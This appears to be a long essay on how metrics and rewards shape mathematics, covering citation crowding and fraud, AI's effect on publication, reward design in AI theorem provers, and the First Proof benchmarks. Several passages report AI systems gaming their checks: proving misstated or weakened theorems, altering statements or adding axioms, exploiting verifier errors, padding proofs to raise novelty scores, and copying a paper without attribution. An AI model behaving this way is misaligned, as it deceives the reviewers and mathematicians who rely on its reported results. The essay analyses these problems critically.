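The other mechanism is competition among new ideas, which Chu and Evans explain with a sandpile. If grains fall slowly, a single one can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none spreads far. A promising idea likewise needs time to pass from reader to reader, and in a crowded field other new ideas may draw attention away before it has spread.

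The citation records matched what they expected:

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to join the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |
| Share of new papers that count as disruptive | 49% | 13% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking never changed. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. New papers in large fields were less likely to reach the top at all, so the short time they took to get there is not a sign of health. The few that reached it were famous almost at once, and hardly any rose gradually as readers came across them. As electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent of papers increased their share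 of citations from 8.6 to 16.7 per cent, while the share of the bottom half fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20.

A correlational study cannot show that the extra papers caused any of this. Fields tend to grow as they age, and an old field may have a stable canon because its early researchers laid good foundations, which then attracted more people. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, concede that they cannot rule this out directly. When they compared years within the same subject and allowed for the passage of time, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation between successive rankings, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add 0.18, little more than a third of the difference in the table, so size still seems to matter, but less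 than the headline figures suggest.

They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. The same people cited the most famous papers more often when the field was publishing more, so the change did not come only from a new generation with different habits.

A field's most-cited papers can stay the same because people keep using them, even while its ideas advance. The most-cited article in molecular biology, published in 1976, describes a method for measuring small quantities of protein. It has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans themselves remark that one could hardly call the field stagnant.

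### Citation fraud in mathematics

Mathematics is unusually vulnerable to citation manipulation because mathematicians publish and cite so little that a small group of people citing one another can reach the top of a ranking. The field looks unpromising for fraud because, as Jones points out in *Beating Back Fraud in Mathematics*, mathematicians have small grants, and a faked equation is surely easier to spot than faked experimental data. But people who want to look successful can manipulate citations without faking any equations.

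Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers. In November 2023 it dropped mathematics from the list because of concerns about citation manipulation. The decision prompted the International Mathematical Union and the International Council of Industrial and Applied Mathematics to set up a working group to investigate. *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (Agricola, Heller and colleagues, 2025), which presents the group's work, examines the 89 mathematicians on the 2019 list. Eleven of them had China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics programme, as their main affiliation, compared with three at Stanford.

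Much of the analysis comes from Edward Dunne, then executive editor of the database Mathematical Reviews. He compared the list with the winners of 29 major prizes and found that only five of the 89 had won one. None of the 89 worked in algebra or geometry. He also calculated what share of each person's citations came from their own papers. The median was 12.9 per cent for researchers on the list, 6.9 per cent for the thousand most-cited authors in Mathematical Reviews, and 0.2 per cent for people who had won one of the prizes since 2000.

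The small overlap with prizewinners is weaker evidence of manipulation than the affiliations and self-citations. Prize committees favour number theory and algebraic geometry, where people may cite less, so the list could have differed from theirs even if nobody had manipulated citations. Seven of the 89 also appear in a database of retracted papers, mainly because of plagiarism, duplication or suspected links to paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake articles.

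Universities gain from such lists because the influential Shanghai university ranking counts highly cited researchers. China Medical University was among the world's top 300 in 2022 and had dropped into the top 500 by 2024, after the list stopped including mathematics. There is also a market in citations. In 2024, a broker offered a co-worker of Ilka Agricola, who led the working group, a "thank you fee" for citing papers from a list.

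This corruption of the number is an example of Campbell's law. The group's second report, *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), warns that money goes to poor mathematical research while better work may lose its funding. It also describes how journals without credible refereeing let people publish "proofs" of famous conjectures, which can make it unclear whether a question is still open. Neither report estimates how much mathematics has been lost in this way, and systematic studies of fraudulent publishing are rare.

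Citation counts can mislead even without fraud. The mathematician Fatiha Alabau-Boussouira gave an example in a comment under Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025). A 2014 article proposing a new kind of derivative had 2,831 citations in one major index by January 2026, but in her view it largely paraphrases basic calculus. If she is right, the citation count is a poor measure of the article's value, even if its theorems are true. This case resembles the worry about AI proofs more closely than the paid citations do.

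### Keeping a measure useful

Even critics of metrics see why people use them. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that counts save evaluators much time and leave less room for ambiguity. Reading work carefully is slow, and committees may instead rely on friendship or the name of a university. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (2026) discusses a book whose contributors blame evaluation systems for much of the gaming. They want assessment to take more account of context, but they don't want to abolish it.

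Mathematics returned to Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers in 2025, with 65 researchers. Clarivate explains in *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) that its analysts now remove suspicious mathematics papers before they begin the calculation. The company does not publish its thresholds and may adjust them each year, which keeps the measure useful by making it harder to target.

Retraction Watch reports that Clarivate also consulted the mathematician Domingo Docampo, whose algorithm weights each citation by the quality of its source, and that his results agreed with the company's. Two citation algorithms could agree and both be wrong, so repeating Dunne's comparisons would be a better test. Across all fields, the number of people Clarivate excluded over integrity concerns rose from about 500 in 2022 to 2,400 in 2025. Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2026* (2026) lists 60 awards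 in mathematics.

Targets can help when they are hard to reach without doing the work. In *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics*, Schubotz and Solovej (2025) describe how zbMATH Open, a European database of mathematical papers, can stop covering a journal whose practices deteriorate. This gives a publisher that wants to stay in the database a reason to keep up its refereeing. Famous open problems were targets of this kind while solving one usually took a new idea.

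### What AI has done to output and breadth

Polished academic prose used to take effort, and readers treated it as a rough sign of care. AI has made it easy to produce. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, including mathematics papers, and used word patterns in the abstracts to detect when an author had begun writing with a language model. After that point, authors on arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics, posted 36 per cent more papers than similar authors who had not adopted one. The increase was 53 per cent on a biology server and 60 per cent on a social science server.

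Good prose became a negative signal in papers with signs of AI use. In these papers, more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while in papers without such signs it went with a higher chance. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The reversal didn't require cheating, so it is a better parallel to easily produced proofs than citation fraud is.

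AI users also seemed to read more widely. They cited books 12 per cent more often, and the works they cited were slightly newer and less famous. If this continued, it would counteract the tendency to cite famous papers that Chu and Evans found in crowded fields.

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. Batches of papers that used AI covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than batches of other papers. Follow-on engagement among scientists was also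 22 per cent lower. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards topics with plenty of data.

The two findings are compatible because Hao and colleagues measured the topics people work on when they use AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues measured what people read and cite when they write with language models. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of Hao and colleagues' collection, so the narrower range of topics among them does not mean that the range across science as a whole shrank by 4.63 per cent. The collection also left out mathematics. Kusumegi and colleagues could not establish cause, since people may turn to a language model when they already have more papers to write.

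Neither study covers AI that proves theorems. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) includes mathematics papers among its 2.5 million, but the latest are from 2025, before the AI-generated proofs of 2026.

### What carries over to proofs

Citations are easy to fake. Smaldino and McElreath describe an experiment in which researchers invented an author, wrote six fake papers citing the researchers' own work and put them on a university server. Google Scholar counted the citations, and the researchers' citation scores rose dramatically. A sound proof checker, by contrast, will not accept a proof of a false theorem, provided that the formal statement is the intended one. Schubotz and Solovej therefore hope that formal verification will leave less room for fabricated claims and accidental errors. Verification would not stop anyone from buying citations to a true theorem,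 however.

A checker would also change Smaldino and McElreath's model. If a perfect, free test removed every false result before publication, the careless lab would publish eight true results and the careful lab five, so the careless lab would be better. The case against rewarding output largely disappears if people want only true results.

The trade-off between care and output returns if mathematicians want explanations as well as correct proofs. A mathematician who spends months making a proof readable produces fewer proofs, just as a careful lab starts fewer studies. If hiring committees count proofs, those who skip the explaining will get more of the jobs and train more of the students, and proof checkers won't flag the missing explanations. Nobody has simulated this scenario, and committees could prevent it by reading what candidates write.

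You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, offer a way to see which part of the problem a checker solves. In their model, reviewers check a share q of papers thoroughly and judge the rest by cheap signals such as polish. If claims arrive at four times the rate that reviewers can check, q is a quarter. The correlation between a paper's score and its real value is then

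ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where r compares the variance of the errors in quick judgements with the variance in real value. If the two are equal, r is 1 and the correlation is 0.8, down from 1 when reviewers check everything. Authors respond to the change. Once reviewers check few enough papers, effort spent on appearance pays better than effort spent on substance, even in a field whose past judgements were excellent.

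A proof assistant can bring q close to 1 for correctness, no matter how many proofs arrive. But You et al. define a mathematics paper's value as correctness together with conceptual novelty, and people still have to judge the novelty. As AI produces more proofs that are correct, people can examine a smaller share of them for new ideas.

The crowding that Chu and Evans describe carries over to mathematics most directly, because it can happen even if every paper is correct. How badly it would affect mathematics depends on what counts as a field. Agricola and colleagues' figures imply about 120,000 papers in 2023 across some 60 subject areas, an average of 2,000 per area. If mathematicians mostly follow their own area, the average area is still near the small end of Chu and Evans's range, where the most-cited papers change often. A tenfold increase from AI would bring that average to 20,000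 papers a year. In Chu and Evans's data, the share of new papers that count as disruptive has already fallen to 27 per cent in fields with 10,000 papers a year.

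## What AI proof systems are rewarded for

Papers and citations became targets because committees found them easy to count. Developers of AI proof systems choose their target explicitly and write it into the training program as a reward, a number the program calculates for every attempted proof. In the systems that developers have described in detail, the reward depends mainly on whether a checker accepts the proof.

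### The training loop

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes one such system in unusual detail. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built the system to write proofs in Lean. It solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, within nine hours. ByteDance trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

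An attempt begins when the model receives a theorem as a formal statement, sometimes with a proof in ordinary language as a guide. The model reasons in words and can call on Lean, a search engine for Mathlib, and a Python interpreter for numerical experiments. It sends Lean one lemma, or intermediate result, at a time, and can build on every lemma that Lean accepts. The attempt ends when Lean verifies the whole theorem or the model reaches a limit, which in ByteDance's experiments was 28 tool calls or about 64,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The reward for an attempt p at a statement s is

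R(s, p) = 1 if Lean verifies p as a complete proof of s, and −1 otherwise

The training algorithm compares this reward with an estimate of the model's usual reward. It makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the attempt if the reward was above the estimate, and less likely if it was below. A cap limits the size of each update.

The team also selected problems by difficulty, leaving out those the model could not prove before this stage and those it had already proved more than three times in trial runs. Over more than 1,000 updates, the share of training attempts that ended in a verified proof rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 90 per cent.

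Other developers have used slightly different rewards. ByteDance's earlier *Seed-Prover* (2025) used a reward of 1 or 0, with a penalty to encourage the model to write lemmas before attempting the main theorem. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds credit for individual steps that Lean accepts, which raised one small model's score on a standard test by about a percentage point. This reward is more detailed but still concerns correctness, since it roughly tracks how likely a partial proof is to lead to a valid one. The systems that solved the most famous problems of 2026 may use other rewards.

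### Two proofs, one reward

Lean accepts two proofs of the rule that a whole number and its fifth power end in the same digit. One uses Fermat's theorem and shows why the rule holds, and the other checks ten cases. Suppose a model produces the first with probability a and the second with probability b, and otherwise fails. Its expected reward is

a + b − (1 − a − b) = 2(a + b) − 1

The expected reward depends only on the sum of a and b. It is 0 for a model that finds the Fermat argument 40 per cent of the time and the ten-case check 10 per cent of the time, and also for a model with the two figures reversed. If a model finds the case check four times as often as the Fermat argument, training also reinforces it four times as often, and nothing in the reward counteracts this.

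Published figures suggest that such a reward does not lead to ever longer proofs. As Seed-Prover 1.5 trained, its average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, and its tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. The Chinese company Meituan favoured shorter attempts when it chose examples for its system *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) to imitate. Seed-Prover's figures cover all of the model's working, however, so its finished proofs may not have become shorter.

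Long proofs more likely come from how these systems tackle hard theorems. Seed-Prover 1.5 splits a theorem into lemmas and tries to prove or disprove each one. It splits the lemmas it can't settle again, until it has proved every piece or reached its maximum depth. ByteDance's team says a complex theorem typically takes thousands of lines of Lean. The reward gives the system no incentive to look for a shorter proof afterwards.

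Case analysis is similarly easy for a machine. A person who faces 10,000 cases has a strong motive to look for an idea that avoids them, but a proof system can work through them all if Lean finishes in time. The time limit can be strict. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, for example, allowed 15 seconds per proof.

Such limits can also encourage good ideas. ByteDance's team found that where the model's answers had become much shorter, it had often learned to find the key lemma sooner. The reward encourages insight whenever it is the easiest way to get a proof accepted, and on some hard theorems it may be the only way.

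### Misstated problems

A system also earns full reward for proving a formal statement that is easier than the intended problem. A model may also change the theorem inside its own proof, or add an axiom that immediately implies the result. To prevent this, LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers wrote a program that compares the structure of the submitted theorem with the original and rejects any mismatch. They use a second language model to judge whether a formal statement means the same as the problem in ordinary language, which is a less reliable test.

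Training makes gaps in the checks more serious because a model that exploits one by chance becomes more likely to do so again. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. As the model produces more wrong answers that the checker accepts, its average reward can rise while its real performance falls. An experiment with a language model showed this pattern, and a correction based on auditing some of the answers reversed it.

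Misstatements are common even in carefully reviewed collections. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a project led by Google DeepMind that has put 7,559 mathematical statements into Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove them, and people who inspect the results mostly find misstated problems. Contributors have fixed 291 of these. At least 83 per cent were translation errors, in which the Lean version did not match an accurate and explicit original. In the rest, the original left out a condition or was wrong.

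Some examples come from the hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed, which a website now catalogues. Problem 978 asked whether, for a certain kind of polynomial f of degree k, f(n) is free of (k − 2)th powers for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to that power divides it. For some of these polynomials, one such prime power divides every value, so the answer is trivially no. A system could have settled the question as written by producing such a polynomial. People who tried to formalize the problem noticed the gap, and the website now includes the missing conditions.

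A proof of a flawed formal statement can still be useful. Boris Alexeev used the AI prover Aristotle on a formal version of Erdős Problem 124 that contained an unintended extra assumption. Aristotle's proof did not use the assumption, so it also proved the statement without that assumption.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof solved a famous problem exactly as stated but left a natural question open. The official prize problem, about equations that describe fluid flow, can be settled by proving any one of four alternatives. OpenAI proved the two in which the solution breaks down while a suitable external force acts on the fluid. Its formal proof used the statement already in Formal Conjectures with only technical changes, so nobody could suspect OpenAI of tailoring the statement to the proof. The proof does not decide whether the solution can break down when no force acts.

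A system can also "solve" an open problem by finding an answer somebody has already published. Recovering a forgotten solution is useful, but it should not count as a new one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents its proof as the first recognised case in which AI autonomously solved an Erdős problem for which nobody could find an earlier solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof in January 2026. The claim is worded cautiously because a contributor called KoishiChan had often found earlier literature for problems that AI had supposedly solved.

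### Three rounds of First Proof

Benchmarks, which are sets of problems with a fixed way of scoring, give developers another target. The First Proof project has run three tests with unpublished research problems. *First Proof* (2026), the organisers' first paper, said they began the tests because most mathematical benchmarks used contest questions, which have little in common with research, and because nobody knew how well AI could solve research problems without an expert's help. The paper covered only the last stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and the concepts, and warned readers not to treat its list of problems as a benchmark yet.

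| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the AI systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who judged the solutions | Volunteers, in an online discussion | About 30 expert referees | About 30 expert referees |
| Maximum length of the human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Problems solved by at least one system, out of 10 | 6 to 8 (Litt's estimate) | 7 | 10 |

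Both the problems and the scoring changed, so the rise from 7 to 10 doesn't cleanly measure progress. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the second and third rounds.

Daniel Litt's estimate for the first round, which Bessis quotes, combines all the attempts people posted. Two of the ten problems turned out to already have solutions in the literature. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes how staff helped its model. They sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy or asked for more detail after hearing from experts. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts themselves.

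In the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves. The systems had 24 hours for the ten problems and no human help. At least two referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. They had to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", a passing grade, "however bad the exposition or citations".

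Like the training reward, this rule gave the same result to proofs of different quality. On the first problem, two systems gave similar arguments. The referees thought one was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human solution, while the other was so pedantic that they struggled to follow its reasoning. Both received "minor revisions". On another problem, the human solution's main novelty was a link to a conjecture almost 40 years old. The system ProofCouncil missed the link, but it passed because its mathematics was correct, and the referees considered part of it genuinely new.

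Solutions could also pass despite serious attribution faults. The second problem, by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of one he had recently solved in a paper. Several systems followed that paper closely, in places line by line and with the same labels, without citing it or without acknowledging how much they relied on it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

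The organisers responded by changing the scoring. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. Incorrect answers now earn negative marks. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, a system should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. Siege, an entry from Anthropic, left five problems blank and solved three of the other five. Seed-Prover 1.5's training reward gives no incentive to abstain, because giving up earns the same −1 as a wrong proof.

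ProofCouncil, built by academic researchers, came first with nine correct solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ProofCouncil uses, solved seven on its own. In its press release, First Proof (2026) put the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

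Those extra marks depend on expert readers, so people who reuse the problems may drop the marks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tested another system on the third-round problems and had a language model compare that system's results with the published answers. The paper states that these grades are not reviews of the proofs.

### Whether to publish a score at all

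Bessis admires the First Proof team but considers the exercise dangerous. He wrote in April that the first problems were closer to technical lemmas than to serious research, and that the public might not know the difference. He expected that if a company had scored ten out of ten, there would have been headlines that AI had beaten the world's top mathematicians. He thinks no better benchmark is possible, because the real value of mathematics is how it changes the way people think, which nobody can define precisely enough to score. Benchmarks therefore have to test problem-solving, and he sees a real possibility that AI will become supreme at that long before it can build concepts.

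Abouzaid and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving theorems, and admit they have no concrete proposal for measuring it. But they want mathematicians and the public to have accurate information about what AI can do.

The first headlines erred in the opposite direction from the one Bessis feared. In June, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) converted a score of seven problems out of ten into a school grade, and Nature reported that the models had not matched the skills of top mathematicians. Four months later, the best system solved nine problems with longer proofs. First Proof's own headline gave the score as "up to 9/10", and its list of findings mentioned the weak exposition near the end. Any single score is likely to leave out such details, whether it makes AI look good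 or bad.

Without independent tests, the public would have to rely on the companies' own counts. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the results that OpenAI released in October. The results cover 372 of the about 4,000 problems that the model attempted. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The release also includes 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI ranked as most important. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the accompanying Lean proofs matched the original problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the problems.

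First Proof gives readers much more evidence. It chose the problems itself, and it publishes the failures, referees' reports and costs along with the successes. Bessis is right that its scores leave out most of what he values, but companies would have advertised their own scores even if First Proof had published none.

Gangloff suggests replacing the single total with separate tests of different kinds of creativity. One kind is finding an example that meets fixed conditions, and another is inventing a new concept, as Galois did. In August he observed that AI's successes had been mostly of the first kind. Leech and colleagues found that only 21 per cent of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, so AI now also proves general statements in large numbers. But a general proof need not contain a new concept, and Gangloff's proposal would test for new concepts directly.

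### Training on more than finished proofs

An AI assistant that works alongside a mathematician, sometimes called a mathematical copilot, needs to know things that finished proofs rarely record, such as why the author tried an approach or what failed first. If developers train a model only on theorems and their proofs, it has little chance to learn how people choose a direction.

The statements that First Proof collected from its problem-setters describe work that a paper can leave out. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors wanted to know whether a certain family of spaces had no holes of any kind. They took about an hour to rule out the simplest holes, then spent two or three hours trying and failing to extend the argument to the next kind. That failure persuaded them to look for a counterexample, and they found one immediately. A paper needs to include only the counterexample, not the failed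 attempt that led them to look for it.

Developers already use some of this material to make their provers stronger. The first Seed-Prover trained on prompts that contained failed attempts and summaries of earlier work. Seed-Prover 1.5 includes a separate model that turns an ordinary proof into an outline of lemmas and is rewarded for more than correctness. An outline earns 1 if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure and a language model scores its quality at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise it earns −1. The quality score depends partly on whether the lemmas are easier to prove than the theorem. The outline is meant to help another program, but developers could use the same method to reward clarity for human readers.

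Such a reward would be much easier to exploit than Lean's verdict. A model could split one step into three trivial lemmas to satisfy the first condition, and ByteDance relies on the judging model to catch this. If the judging model gives higher marks to confident prose or familiar vocabulary, training will produce more of both, and clarity scores can rise without the proofs becoming clearer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* suggests that audits could correct the training. But people would have to read the proofs to audit them for clarity, and those readers' time is already scarce.

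### Measuring whether a proof is new

Developers could also reward a system for finding a proof unlike the known ones. To do that, they need a way to measure the distance between two proofs. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares 19 such measures.

Nikolaou's main test uses proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid's proof multiplies all the primes in a finite list and adds 1, which gives a number whose prime factors cannot be on the list. Nikolaou wrote three versions of this proof and added two others. Christian Goldbach's obtains new primes from a sequence of numbers, no two of which share a prime factor, and Hillel Furstenberg's uses topology, the study of open and closed sets. Most mathematicians would say that the three versions of Euclid's proof are the same proof, that Goldbach's is similar and that Furstenberg's is very different.

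Measures that compare the proofs symbol by symbol failed to separate a rewritten argument from a new one. Measures based on the earlier results each proof depends on gave the expected order, but measures based on what a proof computes reversed it. Given a finite list of primes, Furstenberg's proof produces the same missing prime as Euclid's. Whether Furstenberg's proof is new therefore depends on what one compares. Lean can't settle the question, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as identical.

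Nikolaou argues that a measure must have ten properties before anyone can safely optimize it. In a second test, on 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, the best measures were again based on dependencies and had nine of the ten. He names Goodhart's law as the danger in using such measures.

If developers rewarded a difference in symbols, a system could increase its reward by padding its proofs. One of the versions of Euclid's proof only spells out a step in more detail, which lengthens it from 74 symbols to 119. Measures based on dependencies are harder to game, but padding can still raise them. Suppose the distance between two proofs is 1 minus the share of earlier results they have in common. Two proofs that rest on the same 13 results are at distance 0. If one of them also brings in 13 irrelevant results, they share 13 out of 26 and the distance rises to 0.5, even though neither proof has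 gained a new idea.

Even an undistorted measure of distance would not measure understanding, since an incomprehensible proof may be far from every known one. Nikolaou also proposes uses in which distance is not a reward. People could use a measure to group thousands of machine proofs by argument and read one from each group, or to find the human proof closest to a machine's and give readers a familiar place to start. Because neither use affects a system's reward, the system has no incentive to distort the measure.

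## Where proofs pile up: checking, explaining, refereeing and absorbing

An AI company can stop once a checker accepts a proof, but other people still have most of the work on that proof to do. Tao identified this remaining work by stating a goal for problem-solving, asking how someone could meet it and still disappoint mathematicians, and adding what was missing. After four corrections, he had a pipeline of five stages: generation, verification, exposition, acceptance and canonicalization.

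### One goal becomes five

Tao's first version of the goal is to solve as many open problems as possible, which requires only generation, or producing solutions. Mathematicians knew before AI that this goal was inadequate because it leads to many wrong solutions. Anyone in the field with a public email address was used to receiving supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. His second version therefore adds verification, or confirming that solutions are correct.

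A long, correct proof would meet Tao's second version of the goal even if nobody, including the people who prompted the model, understood it. When Tao wrote in August 2026, the Erdős problems website already held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number of them no expert had volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. Several submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves. Tao's third version of the goal adds exposition, so that other mathematicians can understand the result.

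Even a clearly written proof contributes little if nobody uses it. The fourth version requires acceptance, meaning that other mathematicians understand the result and build it into their own work. Editors and referees do part of this job, mostly unpaid and with little credit. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but Tao thinks they and their tools cannot achieve acceptance on their own.

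The last addition is canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, find "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to related results and put it into textbooks. Tao considers this stage the slowest and the most valuable, since many applications become possible only afterwards.

Decades can pass between the writing of a proof and its absorption by other mathematicians, as happened with Galois's theory of equations. Galois submitted his main paper to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1831, and the referee, Siméon Denis Poisson, could not follow it well enough to judge whether it was correct. Joseph Liouville published the paper in 1846, after Galois's death. Camille Jordan gave the theory a systematic treatment in a textbook of 1870, almost 40 years after Galois submitted the paper.

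The stages don't always come in this order. Experts accepted the ideas of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had finished checking it, and Tao says the pipeline may be oversimplified. The pipeline still helps locate delays, because AI affects the stages unequally. Tao says AI has greatly accelerated generation and verification in many cases, but its record on exposition is mixed. He says it could help journals screen submissions, but he does not believe they can do without human referees. He expects AI to help least with canonicalization, which needs broad agreement among mathematicians.

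Some of the work of canonicalization may go faster than he suggests. Washington University in St. Louis' *Forty-One Hours* describes two papers on Riesz transforms, a topic in analysis. The second reached arXiv about 41 hours after the first and generalised its landmark result in a nontrivial way. Its authors disclosed that they had used a language model for brainstorming and editing but not to find the proof, so the case is weak evidence about AI. It shows that a more general version can appear before most of the field has read the original, though mathematicians will take longer to agree on which version belongs in the textbooks.

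A backlog in absorbing proofs could eventually affect the AI systems that produce them. Tao points out that these systems learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries building and reworking. If new results stay in the form in which a machine first proved them, later systems will have less of this reworked material to learn from.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A pipeline is only as fast as its slowest stage, so speeding up an earlier stage only moves the queue. Once proof assistants make checking fast, proofs that would have waited to be checked wait for someone to explain them instead. The Riemann proof was waiting for an explanation within about a day.

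In the earlier invented example, people produce 100 solutions a year, 60 of them with a new idea, and AI adds 900 more, 45 of them with a new idea. That makes 1,000 solutions and 105 new ideas a year. If mathematicians can absorb only 100 solutions a year, they could just keep up before AI. If they now choose at random because they cannot tell which solutions matter, only about 10 of the 100 they absorb will contain a new idea. That is roughly a sixth as many new ideas as they absorbed before, although AI has raised the number available by 75 per cent. The backlog grows by 900 solutions a year, and clearing the first year's backlog would take nine years even if nobody proved anything else.

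A filter can recover much of the loss. Call a solution "empty" if it contains no new idea, even though it may be true and useful. There are 895 of these. A filter that removes 90 per cent of them and keeps everything else leaves about 90 empty solutions and all 105 valuable ones. People then choose from 195 solutions, and 54 of the 100 they absorb will contain a new idea. In general,

ideas absorbed = C × g / (g + (1 − f) × e)

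where C is the number of solutions people can absorb, g the number with a new idea, e the number of empty ones and f the share of empty ones that the filter removes. The formula holds as long as at least C solutions pass the filter.

| | Solutions to choose from | Share with a new idea | Ideas absorbed | Yearly growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 0 |
| With AI, no filter | 1,000 | 10.5% | 10 or 11 | 900 |
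| Filter removes 90% of empty solutions | 195 | 54% | 54 | 95 |
| Filter removes 95% | 150 | 70% | 70 | 50 |
| Filter removes all of them | 105 | 100% | 100 | 5 |

People learn as much as they did before AI if a filter removes just over 92 per cent of the empty solutions, and more if it removes a larger share. The small difference between harm and benefit comes from the invented figures, and no one has measured the real ones.

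The table's figures hold only if the filter never discards a good solution. If the 90 per cent filter also discarded a third of the solutions with new ideas, people would absorb 44 ideas instead of 54. The filter must also take no expert time to run, which is doubtful if experts have to read a proof to see whether it contains an idea.

The table is also based on people absorbing 100 solutions a year. Without a filter, they would have to absorb 571 to learn 60 ideas. With the 90 per cent filter, they would need to absorb 111, so learning modestly faster from each proof would remove the loss. AI might help them do that if it can explain proofs well.

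The least realistic assumption is that people choose what to read at random. Mathematicians have always used names, journals and recommendations to decide. If authors disclose which solutions came from AI, people can read the 100 human ones first and still learn 60 ideas a year. They would miss the 45 ideas in the AI solutions but would be no worse off than before. The number of ideas they learn would fall to about 10 only if they had no way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

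The calculation counts an unread solution as worthless, but people can use some results, such as the Riemann hypothesis, without understanding the proof. A backlog at the later stages does less harm for these results.

### 722 papers in one day

OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 6 October 2026 is the clearest case of proofs being generated faster than they can be checked, explained, refereed and absorbed. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the 372 results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, or $37,000 to $372,000 in total. If an expert needed only one week to check and explain each result, all 372 would take that person more than seven years.

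Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, which left more than 200 without a full machine check. Besides the three papers OpenAI withdrew, 14 proofs had needed repairs within four days. Leech and colleagues consider that normal for mathematics at the frontier. But when a person submits a paper with a gap, one or two referees look for it, whereas here mathematicians had to search hundreds of papers at once, in most areas of mathematics.

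According to *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026), mathematicians expect anyone who proves a theorem to explain what they did and which steps needed new ideas. If they use an important idea that somebody else explained badly, they should also explain it better. Huiberts accuses OpenAI of failing to attribute ideas and of slicing 372 results into 719 files. She says a journal would make a person who wrote like this revise the work, and a conference would reject it. She regards OpenAI's papers as ordinary bad work, for which the profession already has rules. But those rules depend on the author wanting the paper published, and OpenAI posted its papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where it had no referee to satisfy.

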